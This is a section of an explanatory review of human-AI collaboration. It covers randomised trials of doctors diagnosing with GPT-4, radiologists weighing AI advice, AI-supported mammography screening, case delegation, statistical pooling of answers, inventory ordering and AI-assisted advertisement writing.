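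## Doctors diagnosing with AI advice

Practising doctors are a tougher test of human-AI teams than online workers naming birds, because they have years of training and often know things about a patient that an AI system doesn't. Two influential experiments tested doctors, one on written cases and the other on chest X-rays. In both, the AI was more accurate than most of the doctors, yet its advice improved their performance little or not at all on average. Later trials changed how doctors used the AI. Doctors in these trials did clearly better with the AI than without it, but the teams still didn't outperform the better of the two working alone.

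### The GPT-4 trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial run in late 2023 with 50 American doctors. Of these, 26 were attendings, who have finished their specialist training, and 24 were residents, who haven't. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use the language model GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

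For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the cases and the scoring scheme, reports a maximum of 19 points, with 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps together and 15 for plausible alternatives and well-chosen evidence. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean that someone made the right diagnosis in 90% of cases.

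The median score was 74% for doctors with the usual resources and 76% for doctors who also had GPT-4. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with the usual resources, though the interval is wide (2 to 30) because the estimate is based on only 18 GPT-4 answers to six cases. Doctors with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform doctors without it, and they scored far below GPT-4 alone.

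Doctors who had GPT-4 were more likely to name a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct (odds ratio 1.9), but the confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0. With only fifty doctors, the trial was too small to tell a worthwhile improvement on that measure from chance, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was useless for reaching the right diagnosis.

Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written poor prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other possible reasons, such as doctors sticking to their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of them. The scoring may also have contributed. GPT-4 can write out the evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor who spends nine minutes on a case may leave out some of the evidence she knows.

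The trial is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old and only 8 of the 50 doctors used a language model every week.

### Changing how doctors use the AI

Everett and colleagues ran their trial a year later with 70 doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, set out where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the system. In the AI-first arm, 27 doctors could see the AI's analysis before they answered. In the AI-second arm, 43 doctors answered alone, pasted in the case with their answers, and then revised or kept them. The first answers from this arm also served as the human-alone baseline.

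| | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

In the first trial, doctors with AI closed about a tenth of the gap between doctors alone and AI alone. In the second, they closed more than four-fifths of it when the AI went first and nearly three-fifths when it went second. Neither arm scored higher than the AI. Their scores weren't statistically significantly lower, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial can't show that the teams matched it.

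The scores of doctors alone and AI alone hardly changed between the two trials, so the improvement probably came from how the doctors used the AI. It is harder to say which change mattered, because Everett and colleagues did not test them separately. Pasting in the case meant that every doctor saw a full analysis of it, which may not have happened in the first trial. Comparing the two opinions may also have helped. So may experience, since 39% of the doctors in the second trial used generative AI weekly, compared with 16% in the first.

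After seeing the AI's advice, doctors in the AI-second arm improved their answers in 52 cases and made them worse in 12, as scored on the 4 points for the final diagnosis and next steps. They gained 102 points and lost 13. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come simply from taking a second look. The AI-first result doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing different doctors whom the researchers assigned at random.

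The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering them, but didn't do so reliably. Its own list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. If the AI copies a doctor's diagnoses, it repeats any mistakes in them, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by showing the AI the doctor's answers only after it has produced its own.

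*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on five cases in which they had to decide how to care for a patient rather than make a diagnosis. The half who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. Unlike the doctors in the first diagnosis trial, they benefited from ordinary access to the chatbot, so a special workflow isn't always necessary. But their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone, so this trial also showed no sign of synergy.

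### Radiologists and an accurate X-ray system

In these trials the doctors and the AI read the same written case. In a real clinic the doctor usually has information the AI doesn't, which is one of the main reasons to expect synergy. *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) tested this with professional radiologists reading past chest X-rays. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. The full dataset covers 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases.

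The radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding instead of a yes or no, so the researchers could measure how much an AI prediction changed their assessments. Seeing the history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The predictions tended to improve accuracy when the AI gave a finding a high or low probability and reduce it when the probability was intermediate, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

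To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a result that is six times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if he doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight multiplies the odds by the square root of six, about 2.4, and arrives at 38%. If doctors treat patients whose chance of pneumonia is above 50%, she leaves this patient untreated.

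The researchers measured two errors. One was automation neglect, which means giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own evidence. The other was the double-counting described earlier, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Double-counting gives the AI's evidence too much influence, so the two errors can partly offset each other. They won't do so in every case, because the overlap between what the radiologist and the AI have noticed varies between X-rays.

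*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. The online workers studied by Kong and colleagues also gave the AI too little weight, so the problem is evidently not limited to radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. The AI could handle the X-rays on which it is confident, and a radiologist could read the rest without seeing its predictions. This conclusion would weaken if radiologists learned to weigh the predictions better. Breast-cancer screening trials have since tested ways of dividing the work between radiologists and AI in the care of real patients.

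Radiologists reject less of an AI's advice as they gain experience with it, though this isn't necessarily an improvement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Even then, some rejected half of them and others accepted nearly all.

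These figures measure how often radiologists agreed with the AI, but not whether they were right to. If the AI and the mix of patients stayed the same, then for at least 18% of flagged scans, radiologists in the second year accepted a warning they would have rejected at the start. One of the two verdicts on each such scan must be wrong. Either the radiologists stopped overruling correct warnings, or they began to accept false alarms. A hospital would have to check a sample of the disputed scans to find out which, because the rejection rate would fall in both cases.

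### What the clinical syntheses add

The clinical literature is large, but few studies test the same thing in the same way. Wang and colleagues searched four databases up to June 2025 for peer-reviewed comparisons of clinicians with and without a language model, and only ten studies qualified. Each pooled result rests on two or three of them:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding the language model | 95% confidence interval |
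| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as likely to be right | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined diagnosis and management score | 2 | 4.9 points higher | 0.7 to 9.1 points |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 longer |

The first interval is too wide to be of much use. The second excludes zero, but the prediction interval runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Two studies are too few to show how much results vary between hospitals. The language models also improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%, so doctors still have to check these documents line by line before signing them.

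A larger synthesis of 52 clinical studies supports Wang and colleagues' finding that clinicians with AI don't always beat AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, by Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues (2025), found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the team rarely achieves full synergy. The size of the gains was associated with when clinicians saw the AI's output and how senior they were.

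In the 52 studies, gains were larger when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Other differences between the studies may explain this, but Everett and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning the order in their trial. Overall scores were 3 points higher with the AI first, which could easily be chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This supports the pattern in the 52 studies, but it is a secondary result from one small trial.

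Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's opinion is more persuasive when the doctor hasn't yet formed her own. If so, showing the AI's opinion first raises accuracy when the AI is better at the task, but can lower it when the doctor is better. Asking for the doctor's answer first also gives the hospital the unaided answers it needs to measure how much the doctor's errors overlap with the AI's.

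**Seniority.** Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. We would expect this if juniors start out less accurate and all doctors move partway towards the AI's accuracy. If a junior doctor scores 60%, a senior one 80% and the AI 90%, and each doctor moves halfway to the AI's score, the junior gains 15 points to reach 75% and the senior gains 5 to reach 85%, both still below the AI alone. A larger gain for juniors is therefore not evidence that they are better at judging when to trust the AI.

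The randomised trials don't show a clear difference by seniority. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised residents' scores by 3 points and attendings' by 0.5, and both gains could easily be due to chance. Residents and attendings scored almost the same without AI (74% and 75%), so the AI had hardly any gap to narrow. Everett and colleagues found no significant effect of years of experience. Job title may matter less than how well a doctor does on the particular task, and both trials used general cases that residents see often.

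### AI alone on hard cases

AI systems have become much better at diagnosis since these trials. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The AI or a doctor starts with a short summary, and a separate language model reveals further findings only when specifically asked. This is closer to a doctor's work than reading a finished case, because the AI has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order.

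MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

Microsoft compared the AI with individual doctors and reported no results for doctors using it, so the study can't test augmentation or synergy. It also left out teams of specialists, whom a hospital would normally consult on cases this hard, so a hospital without AI could do better than the 36%.

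Synergy would probably be difficult on such cases, based on a rough calculation. If the AI and the doctor made errors independently, only the AI would be right in 53% of the difficult cases (0.83 × 0.64) and only the doctor in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). Even if the doctor always chose the better of the two answers, accuracy would rise only from 83% to 89%. To beat the AI, the doctor would have to choose correctly in about 90% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. The real room for improvement is probably smaller, since a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The doctor could still help by questioning the AI until it reached an answer that neither had given at first.

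Other recent studies differ on how well AI handles the early steps of a diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's *ai chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a test of 21 general-purpose language models, used without modification. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at listing possible diagnoses earlier on. Microsoft designed its system to gather information step by step, and its results show that the weakness isn't inherent in AI.

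Another *Science* study used the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model matched and often outperformed doctors at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that 67% of o1's early-stage diagnoses were correct or very close. This is stronger evidence than most because the records were real and hadn't been cleaned up for a test. But the AI worked from text and neither saw nor treated the patients.

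### From written cases to patients

Diagnosing from a written case leaves out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and decided which details to record. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to read their trial as support for AI that diagnoses without a doctor. The AI's score of 92% when working alone depended partly on the clinicians who had summarised the cases.

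Written cases probably understate what a doctor could add to a team. She may notice that a patient is more breathless than his notes suggest, or know that he tends to play down pain. This information makes her errors less like the AI's, which increases the room for synergy. The radiology experiment supports this, since patient history improved accuracy and the AI did not have it. The doctor's advantage will shrink as AI systems learn to interview patients and read their full records.

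The mix of patients also affects how far a doctor should trust an AI's warnings. Journals tend to publish difficult, unusual cases, whereas most people who visit a clinic have a common complaint. Suppose an AI detects 90% of patients with a serious disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. About 95% of its warnings would be correct in a test set where half the patients have the disease, but only about 15% would be correct for the same AI in a clinic where 1% have it. A doctor who learned from the test set to trust every warning would order many unnecessary tests in the clinic.

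Few studies follow patients long enough to see whether AI advice improves their health. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for human-AI teams, but usually in short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that rigorous, patient-centred evidence is scarce. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in deaths after the hospitals introduced the embolism system, while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This is mildly reassuring about safety, but deaths are a crude measure because many missed clots don't kill the patient and many patients die of something else.

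Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the AI's assessments with doctors' independent assessments. To test whether the AI's advice improves doctors' diagnoses, they would also need a group of doctors who see its assessment before deciding.

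## Dividing or pooling the work

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw an AI's answer and then made the decision, so the result depended on how well she judged when to follow the AI. Two other arrangements depend less on that judgement. An organisation can divide the work in advance, so that the human and the AI handle different cases or different parts of a task, or it can collect their answers separately and combine them with a formula.

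### The three experiments in the 2024 data

The 2026 meta-analysis linked division of labour to better team results, but the 2024 collection contains only three experiments that tried it.

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) trained an AI model to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and aeroplanes. The model kept the images it predicted it would classify better than a person would and passed on the rest. Each of the 196 online participants classified 20 images. One group received a random selection of the test images. Two other groups received only images the model had passed on, and the researchers told just one of these groups about the AI's role.

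| | Images the AI passed on | All test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 84.5% | 67.1% |
| AI alone | 60% | 75.8% |
| Work divided between them | – | 80.0% |

Vaccaro and colleagues give the team's accuracy as 84%, but in the original paper that figure is people's accuracy on the images passed on to them. The team's accuracy was 80.0%, so it beat the AI by about 4 points instead of 8 or 9, which is still a statistically significant synergy.

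The AI must have passed about 17% of the images to people, or roughly 40 of the 240 in the test set, because people were 24.5 points more accurate than the AI on the images they received and the team gained 4.2 points overall (4.2/24.5). The AI's answer was final on the other 200, so people couldn't replace a correct answer there with a wrong one.

Participants did equally well whether or not they knew that an AI had chosen their images. Hemmer and colleagues suggest that people performed better partly because the selected images made them more confident in their ability. But they may have been more confident simply because the images were easier for people, which is why the model passed them on.

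In the second experiment, people corrected the AI's inputs and the AI made the final assessment. In *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment*, Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2021) recorded stroke patients doing three arm exercises in front of a motion sensor. The AI judged whether each movement was smooth, had a normal range, and was done without compensating with other parts of the body. Therapists could see which measurements the AI had relied on for a patient. They could add or remove measurements, or change the value that counted as normal. They made about nine changes per patient, mostly additions.

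Vaccaro and colleagues report an accuracy of 93% for this combination, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. The original paper uses F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. The system scored 0.83 before the corrections and 0.91 after them, and a second therapist working alone scored 0.79.

There were only 15 patients, and an assessment counted as correct if it matched a single therapist's labels. A more serious problem is that the interface showed therapists how each change would affect the system's performance, for example that adding a certain measurement would raise it by 17%. If that figure came from the same labels that the researchers used for scoring, as seems likely, therapists could raise the score just by keeping every change shown to improve performance, but a clinic would have no such labels for a new patient.

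The third experiment found no synergy. Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, asked 72 freelance writers to summarise Reddit posts or news articles. Some wrote from scratch and others edited a draft by Pegasus, an AI model. On a seven-point scale, Vaccaro and colleagues put the quality at 5.8 for writers alone, 5.5 for edited drafts and 4.7 for the AI's drafts. Editing clearly improved the drafts, but writers did significantly better writing from scratch for Reddit posts, and there was no significant difference for news articles.

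Another group of writers edited human-written drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. For Reddit posts, these drafts were even worse than the AI's, and editing them also produced worse summaries than writing from scratch, so the problem seems to have been poor drafts, whoever wrote them. Dividing a task helps only if each partner gets the part it does better, and Pegasus's summaries were not good enough to use as first drafts. Current models write much better summaries, so the result may not apply to them.

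### How a system learns which cases to hand over

A system that hands over cases needs to predict its own mistakes and those of people. Hemmer and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

1. **Collect human answers to cases with known solutions.** They used 1,200 images that 145 online workers had already classified, and picked one worker's answer per image at random. They set aside 20% of the images for tuning and 20% for the final test.
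2. **Train a classifier on the correct answers.** For each image, it gives a category and a confidence, which serves as an estimate of the probability that it is right.
3. **Train a second model on the workers' answers.** This one estimates the probability that a person would classify the image correctly.
4. **Compare the two probabilities for each new image.** If the person's is higher, the system passes the image on. Otherwise it keeps the image and uses the classifier's answer.
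5. **Measure the result on the test images,** and compare it with the human alone and the AI alone.

Let a(x) be the probability that the AI is right on case x, and h(x) the probability that the person is. If the system knows both, its expected accuracy is the average over all cases of

max(a(x), h(x))

If each case goes to the partner who is better at it, the team's average performance can't be lower than the average of a(x) or h(x), and it is higher than both whenever each partner is better on some of the cases. Donahue and colleagues proved that a team needs the human's weight to vary across cases for synergy. Dividing the work is an extreme version of this, because the human's weight is 1 on the cases she receives and 0 on the rest.

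Suppose an AI is right on 85% of 80 ordinary cases and 60% of 20 unusual ones, so it scores 80 out of 100. A person is right on 70% of the ordinary cases and 85% of the unusual ones, and scores 73. If the AI handles the ordinary cases and passes the unusual ones to the person, the team scores 68 + 17 = 85. But if the system can't identify the unusual cases and passes on 20 at random, the team scores 78.6 on average, which is worse than the AI alone. Dividing the work this way is guaranteed to help only if the system's estimated probabilities are good. An overconfident classifier will keep cases it should pass on.

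Better estimates could probably have raised the team's accuracy a lot in the image experiment. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, at least one of them would be right on 92% of the images, compared with the 80% that the team achieved. The 92% figure would be lower if they tended to get the same images wrong.

The method also needs human answers to many cases with known outcomes, and new answers if the staff or the AI changes. Hemmer and colleagues' system learned how well online workers perform on average, so it could not account for a participant who was unusually good at recognizing birds or boats.

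People tend to choose badly when they decide which cases to give an AI. Fügener, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested delegation in both directions in a classification task in which the AI was better than the participants. Teams outperformed the AI when it handed cases to people, even people who were not very good at the task, but not when people handed cases to the AI. The participants couldn't tell which cases they were likely to get wrong, though they weren't hostile to the AI and tried hard to follow the strategy the researchers had given them. An AI system can estimate this from records of past answers.

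Even handing every case to the better partner has a limit, because only one partner works on each case. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, distinguish between the gain from using the better partner on each case and the gain that arises only when both work on it. Handing cases over can achieve only the first. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment that used images from the same collection, describes images where the second gain would matter. Most people classify them correctly, and those who don't might do so if they looked again with the AI's suggestion in mind. A person who receives such an image without a suggestion gets no prompt to look again.

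### Sorting mammograms

Breast-cancer screening has provided a large real-world test of dividing the work. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray) to miss fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that programmes are short of radiologists.

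The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to select which mammograms need a second reader. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI as an aid while reading. This division is more cautious than the one Agarwal and colleagues suggested for chest X-rays, because a radiologist still looked at every image.

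*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening, so they include cancers that screening missed.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
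| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The interval cancer rates are from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the last two rows are from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

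A 44% reduction means about 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2, so roughly one mammogram in eight had a second reader. The researchers designed the trial to test whether using AI would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a margin set in advance, and it did not. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or about 82 women compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

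The higher detection rate is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but reduced interval cancers by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should provide better evidence. If AI found cancers early that would have grown, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

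MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it tested human augmentation. The radiologists with AI found more cancers with little more than half as many readings. But the trial had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show synergy. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of advising the radiologists. Removing a second reader shouldn't increase detection by itself, so the increase probably came from the advice or from radiologists taking more care over mammograms with a score of 10.

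Norwegian screening data give some idea of what the AI could do alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. A programme could catch most of these cancers by calling back every woman with that score, but if one woman in eight has it, as estimated above, there would be far too many false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of MASAI in which radiologists called back only about 2% of women. An AI working alone would need a much stricter threshold, which would make it miss more cancers.

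The other 12.9% of cancers had scores of 9 or lower, so a programme that let the AI clear those mammograms without the single reader would have missed them. At the detection rate of MASAI's control group, that is 6 or 7 cancers per 10,000 women. A newer version of the AI gave low scores to only 6.5% of the cancers, which would halve the number to about 3. As the AI improves, radiologists will find fewer cancers among the low scores, and health services will have to decide whether those readings are still worth the radiologists' time.

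### Pooling answers by formula

In MASAI the radiologists saw the AI's advice, so it could still mislead them. In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the case went to the meeting where radiologists settle doubtful cases, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the usual two.

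A formula can also combine human and AI answers without a person making the final decision. Steyvers and colleagues (2022) created the collection of distorted images described above and had people and AI models classify them separately. They then combined the answers statistically, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

A simplified version for two possible answers shows how this works. It works with the odds of one of the answers, as in the earlier pneumonia example:

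log(team's odds) = b_H × log(human's odds) + b_A × log(AI's odds)

If the two answers are equally common, both partners judge their own confidence accurately, and their evidence is independent, both weights are 1 and the formula just multiplies the odds. Suppose a person is 70% sure that a picture shows a dog, and the AI is 80% sure it shows a cat. The odds of a cat are 3/7 × 4 = 1.7, a probability of 63%, so the team answers "cat". If the person were 90% sure of the dog, the odds of a cat would be 1/9 × 4 = 0.44, and the team would answer "dog".

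Now suppose that each partner is sure on half of the cases and unsure on the other half, independently of the other. The person is right 90% of the time when she is sure and 60% when she isn't, or 75% overall. For the AI the figures are 95% and 65%, or 80% overall. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| | Person sure | Person unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI sure | 95% | 95% |
| AI unsure | 90% | 65% |

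The average is 86%, 6 points better than the AI alone. All the gain comes from the quarter of cases when the person is sure and the AI isn't.

Pooling avoids over-reliance because the person answers without seeing the AI's answer, so a persuasive mistake can't sway her. It also avoids giving the AI too little weight, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did, because the weight depends on the AI's past reliability, not on the person's trust in it.

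But pooling saves no human time, because both partners must answer every case. It also requires the person to give confidence ratings that separate her better answers from her worse ones. Partners are often overconfident or share evidence, so the organisation needs past cases, with both partners' answers and the correct solutions, to set weights that correct for this. Well-calibrated confidence alone isn't enough, as the earlier example of the clinic with 200 patients showed.

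A formula of this kind also doesn't use the reasons behind an answer, which may be why Kong and colleagues' simulated rule did slightly worse than real workers with access to the weaker language model.

The system for stroke patients also pooled judgements, by averaging the scores of a neural network and a set of rules written by therapists, each weighted by its F1 score. At first the network scored 0.81 and the rules 0.58, and pooling them gave 0.83, which was not a significant improvement. After the therapists had corrected the rules for each patient, the rules scored 0.76 and the pooled system 0.91. The scores after correction may be too high for the reason given earlier, but the pattern makes sense, because pooling has more to offer when the weaker of the two methods is nearly as good as the stronger.

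### Ordering stock in three steps

On average, human-AI teams did worse on decision tasks than the better partner alone, but a recent experiment is a clear exception. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played a game about stocking a shop. In each period they chose how many units of a product to order, then saw how many customers wanted to buy. They earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold units. Deliveries could arrive late or never.

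In the most successful arrangement, a formula, a language model and a person worked in a fixed order:

1. **The formula** estimates the average demand and its scatter from past sales, and recommends an order.
2. **The language model** reads this recommendation along with the product description, the date and the delivery history. It keeps or changes the order and explains why.
3. **The person** reads the model's recommendation and reasons, and places the final order.

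The formula sets a target stock level using the ratio p/(p + h), where p is the profit on a sale and h is the cost of storing a unit for one period. If a sale earns $4 and storage costs $1, the ratio is 0.8, so the target is enough stock to meet demand in 80% of periods. For a product with immediate delivery, an average demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 117 units. If 30 are already in stock, the recommended order is 87.

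Each participant played three games, one under each of the arrangements that involved a person. The scores are profits on a common scale:

| Arrangement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, then person | 0.466 |
| Formula, then language model | 0.482 |
| Formula, then language model, then person | 0.534 |
| Formula, then language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

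The full team of person, formula and language model scored 0.534, which was 11% higher than the formula and language model without a person (0.482) and 15% higher than people with only the formula. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers had preregistered their analysis. The table has no result for people without the formula, though it seems unlikely that they would have done better.

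The formula, the language model and the people made different mistakes. The formula assumes that future demand will resemble past demand. The language model could draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that swimwear sells seasonally, and was good at detecting sudden changes in demand. But it sometimes mistook random variation for a real change and lost track of orders in transit. People could step in when the model's reasoning was poor, for instance when it didn't recognize that a delivery was never going to arrive.

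The sequence of the first two steps also mattered. In a separate test without people, on 1,320 simulated products, the language model scored 0.494 alone and 0.501 when it estimated demand and the formula then calculated the order. It scored 0.538 when the formula went first and the model then made the decision.

Baek and colleagues show that in each of three games, some players did better with the language model's advice than both they and the AI would have done alone. The minimum share of such players was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. An average gain would not be enough to show this, because it could come from weak players following the AI while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues instead compare how the scores were distributed. Suppose 70% of players with advice earn more than a certain amount, only 30% of players without it do, and the AI alone earns less than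 that amount. Then at least 40% of players must have done better with the advice than both they and the AI would have done alone.

The experiment was small, with three products and one class. Its language models, at least in the simulated tests, were fast and cheap, and a stronger model might detect a lost delivery without help. The work was also only partly divided, because the last step was the usual arrangement in which a person sees an AI's recommendation and decides. Conditions for that step were unusually good, since players could read the model's reasons and saw the actual demand before each new order.

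In the fifth arrangement, the language model placed the orders and the person could give it strategic guidance every four periods. This scored 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 that the formula and model achieved without human help, though the gap could be due to chance. People improved the AI's results when they could change every order, but not when they could only give guidance every four periods.

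## Writing, design and other creative work with AI

Creative work may let people and AI divide the labour without anyone planning it. In a decision task, both usually answer the same question, and the team has to choose between their answers. A story, advertisement or product proposal has many parts, so a person can supply what she knows about the customer or the point of the story and leave the routine writing to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested this in 2024 to explain why teams did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, although the gain on creation tasks was not statistically significant.

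Humans and AI performed nearly equally on creation tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 data, which is promising for synergy only if the two are good at different things and people know what those are. For example, suppose judges score an advertisement by averaging a mark for the text and a mark for the picture. A person working alone gets 4 for the text and 6 for the picture, and an AI gets 6 and 4, so each averages 5. Together they can get 6 if the AI writes the text and the person chooses the picture, but they get 4 if they split the work the other way round.

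### Advertisements with a human or an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 online participants with either another person or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. Human partners could do the same, so the human pairs also had an AI image generator.

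The experiment shows what changes when an AI replaces a human partner. It had no arm in which a person or an AI worked alone, so it can't show augmentation or synergy.

Other people rated the advertisements on a seven-point scale. The human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than the human pairs for text and 0.14 points lower for pictures. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either group's advertisements.

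People handed much of the writing to the AI, which did 58% of the text work, compared with the 50% that a human partner does on average by definition. Teams that delegated more got higher text ratings, but people chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them may explain this. The pictures got worse, so the division of labour was only partial. Ju and Aral suggest this was because the AI was a poor judge of pictures, whereas two people can discuss which one is more appealing.

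Participants with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 advertisements each, 50% more than the 3.8 or so from each participant with a human partner. A human pair still produced more in total, about 7.7. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down.

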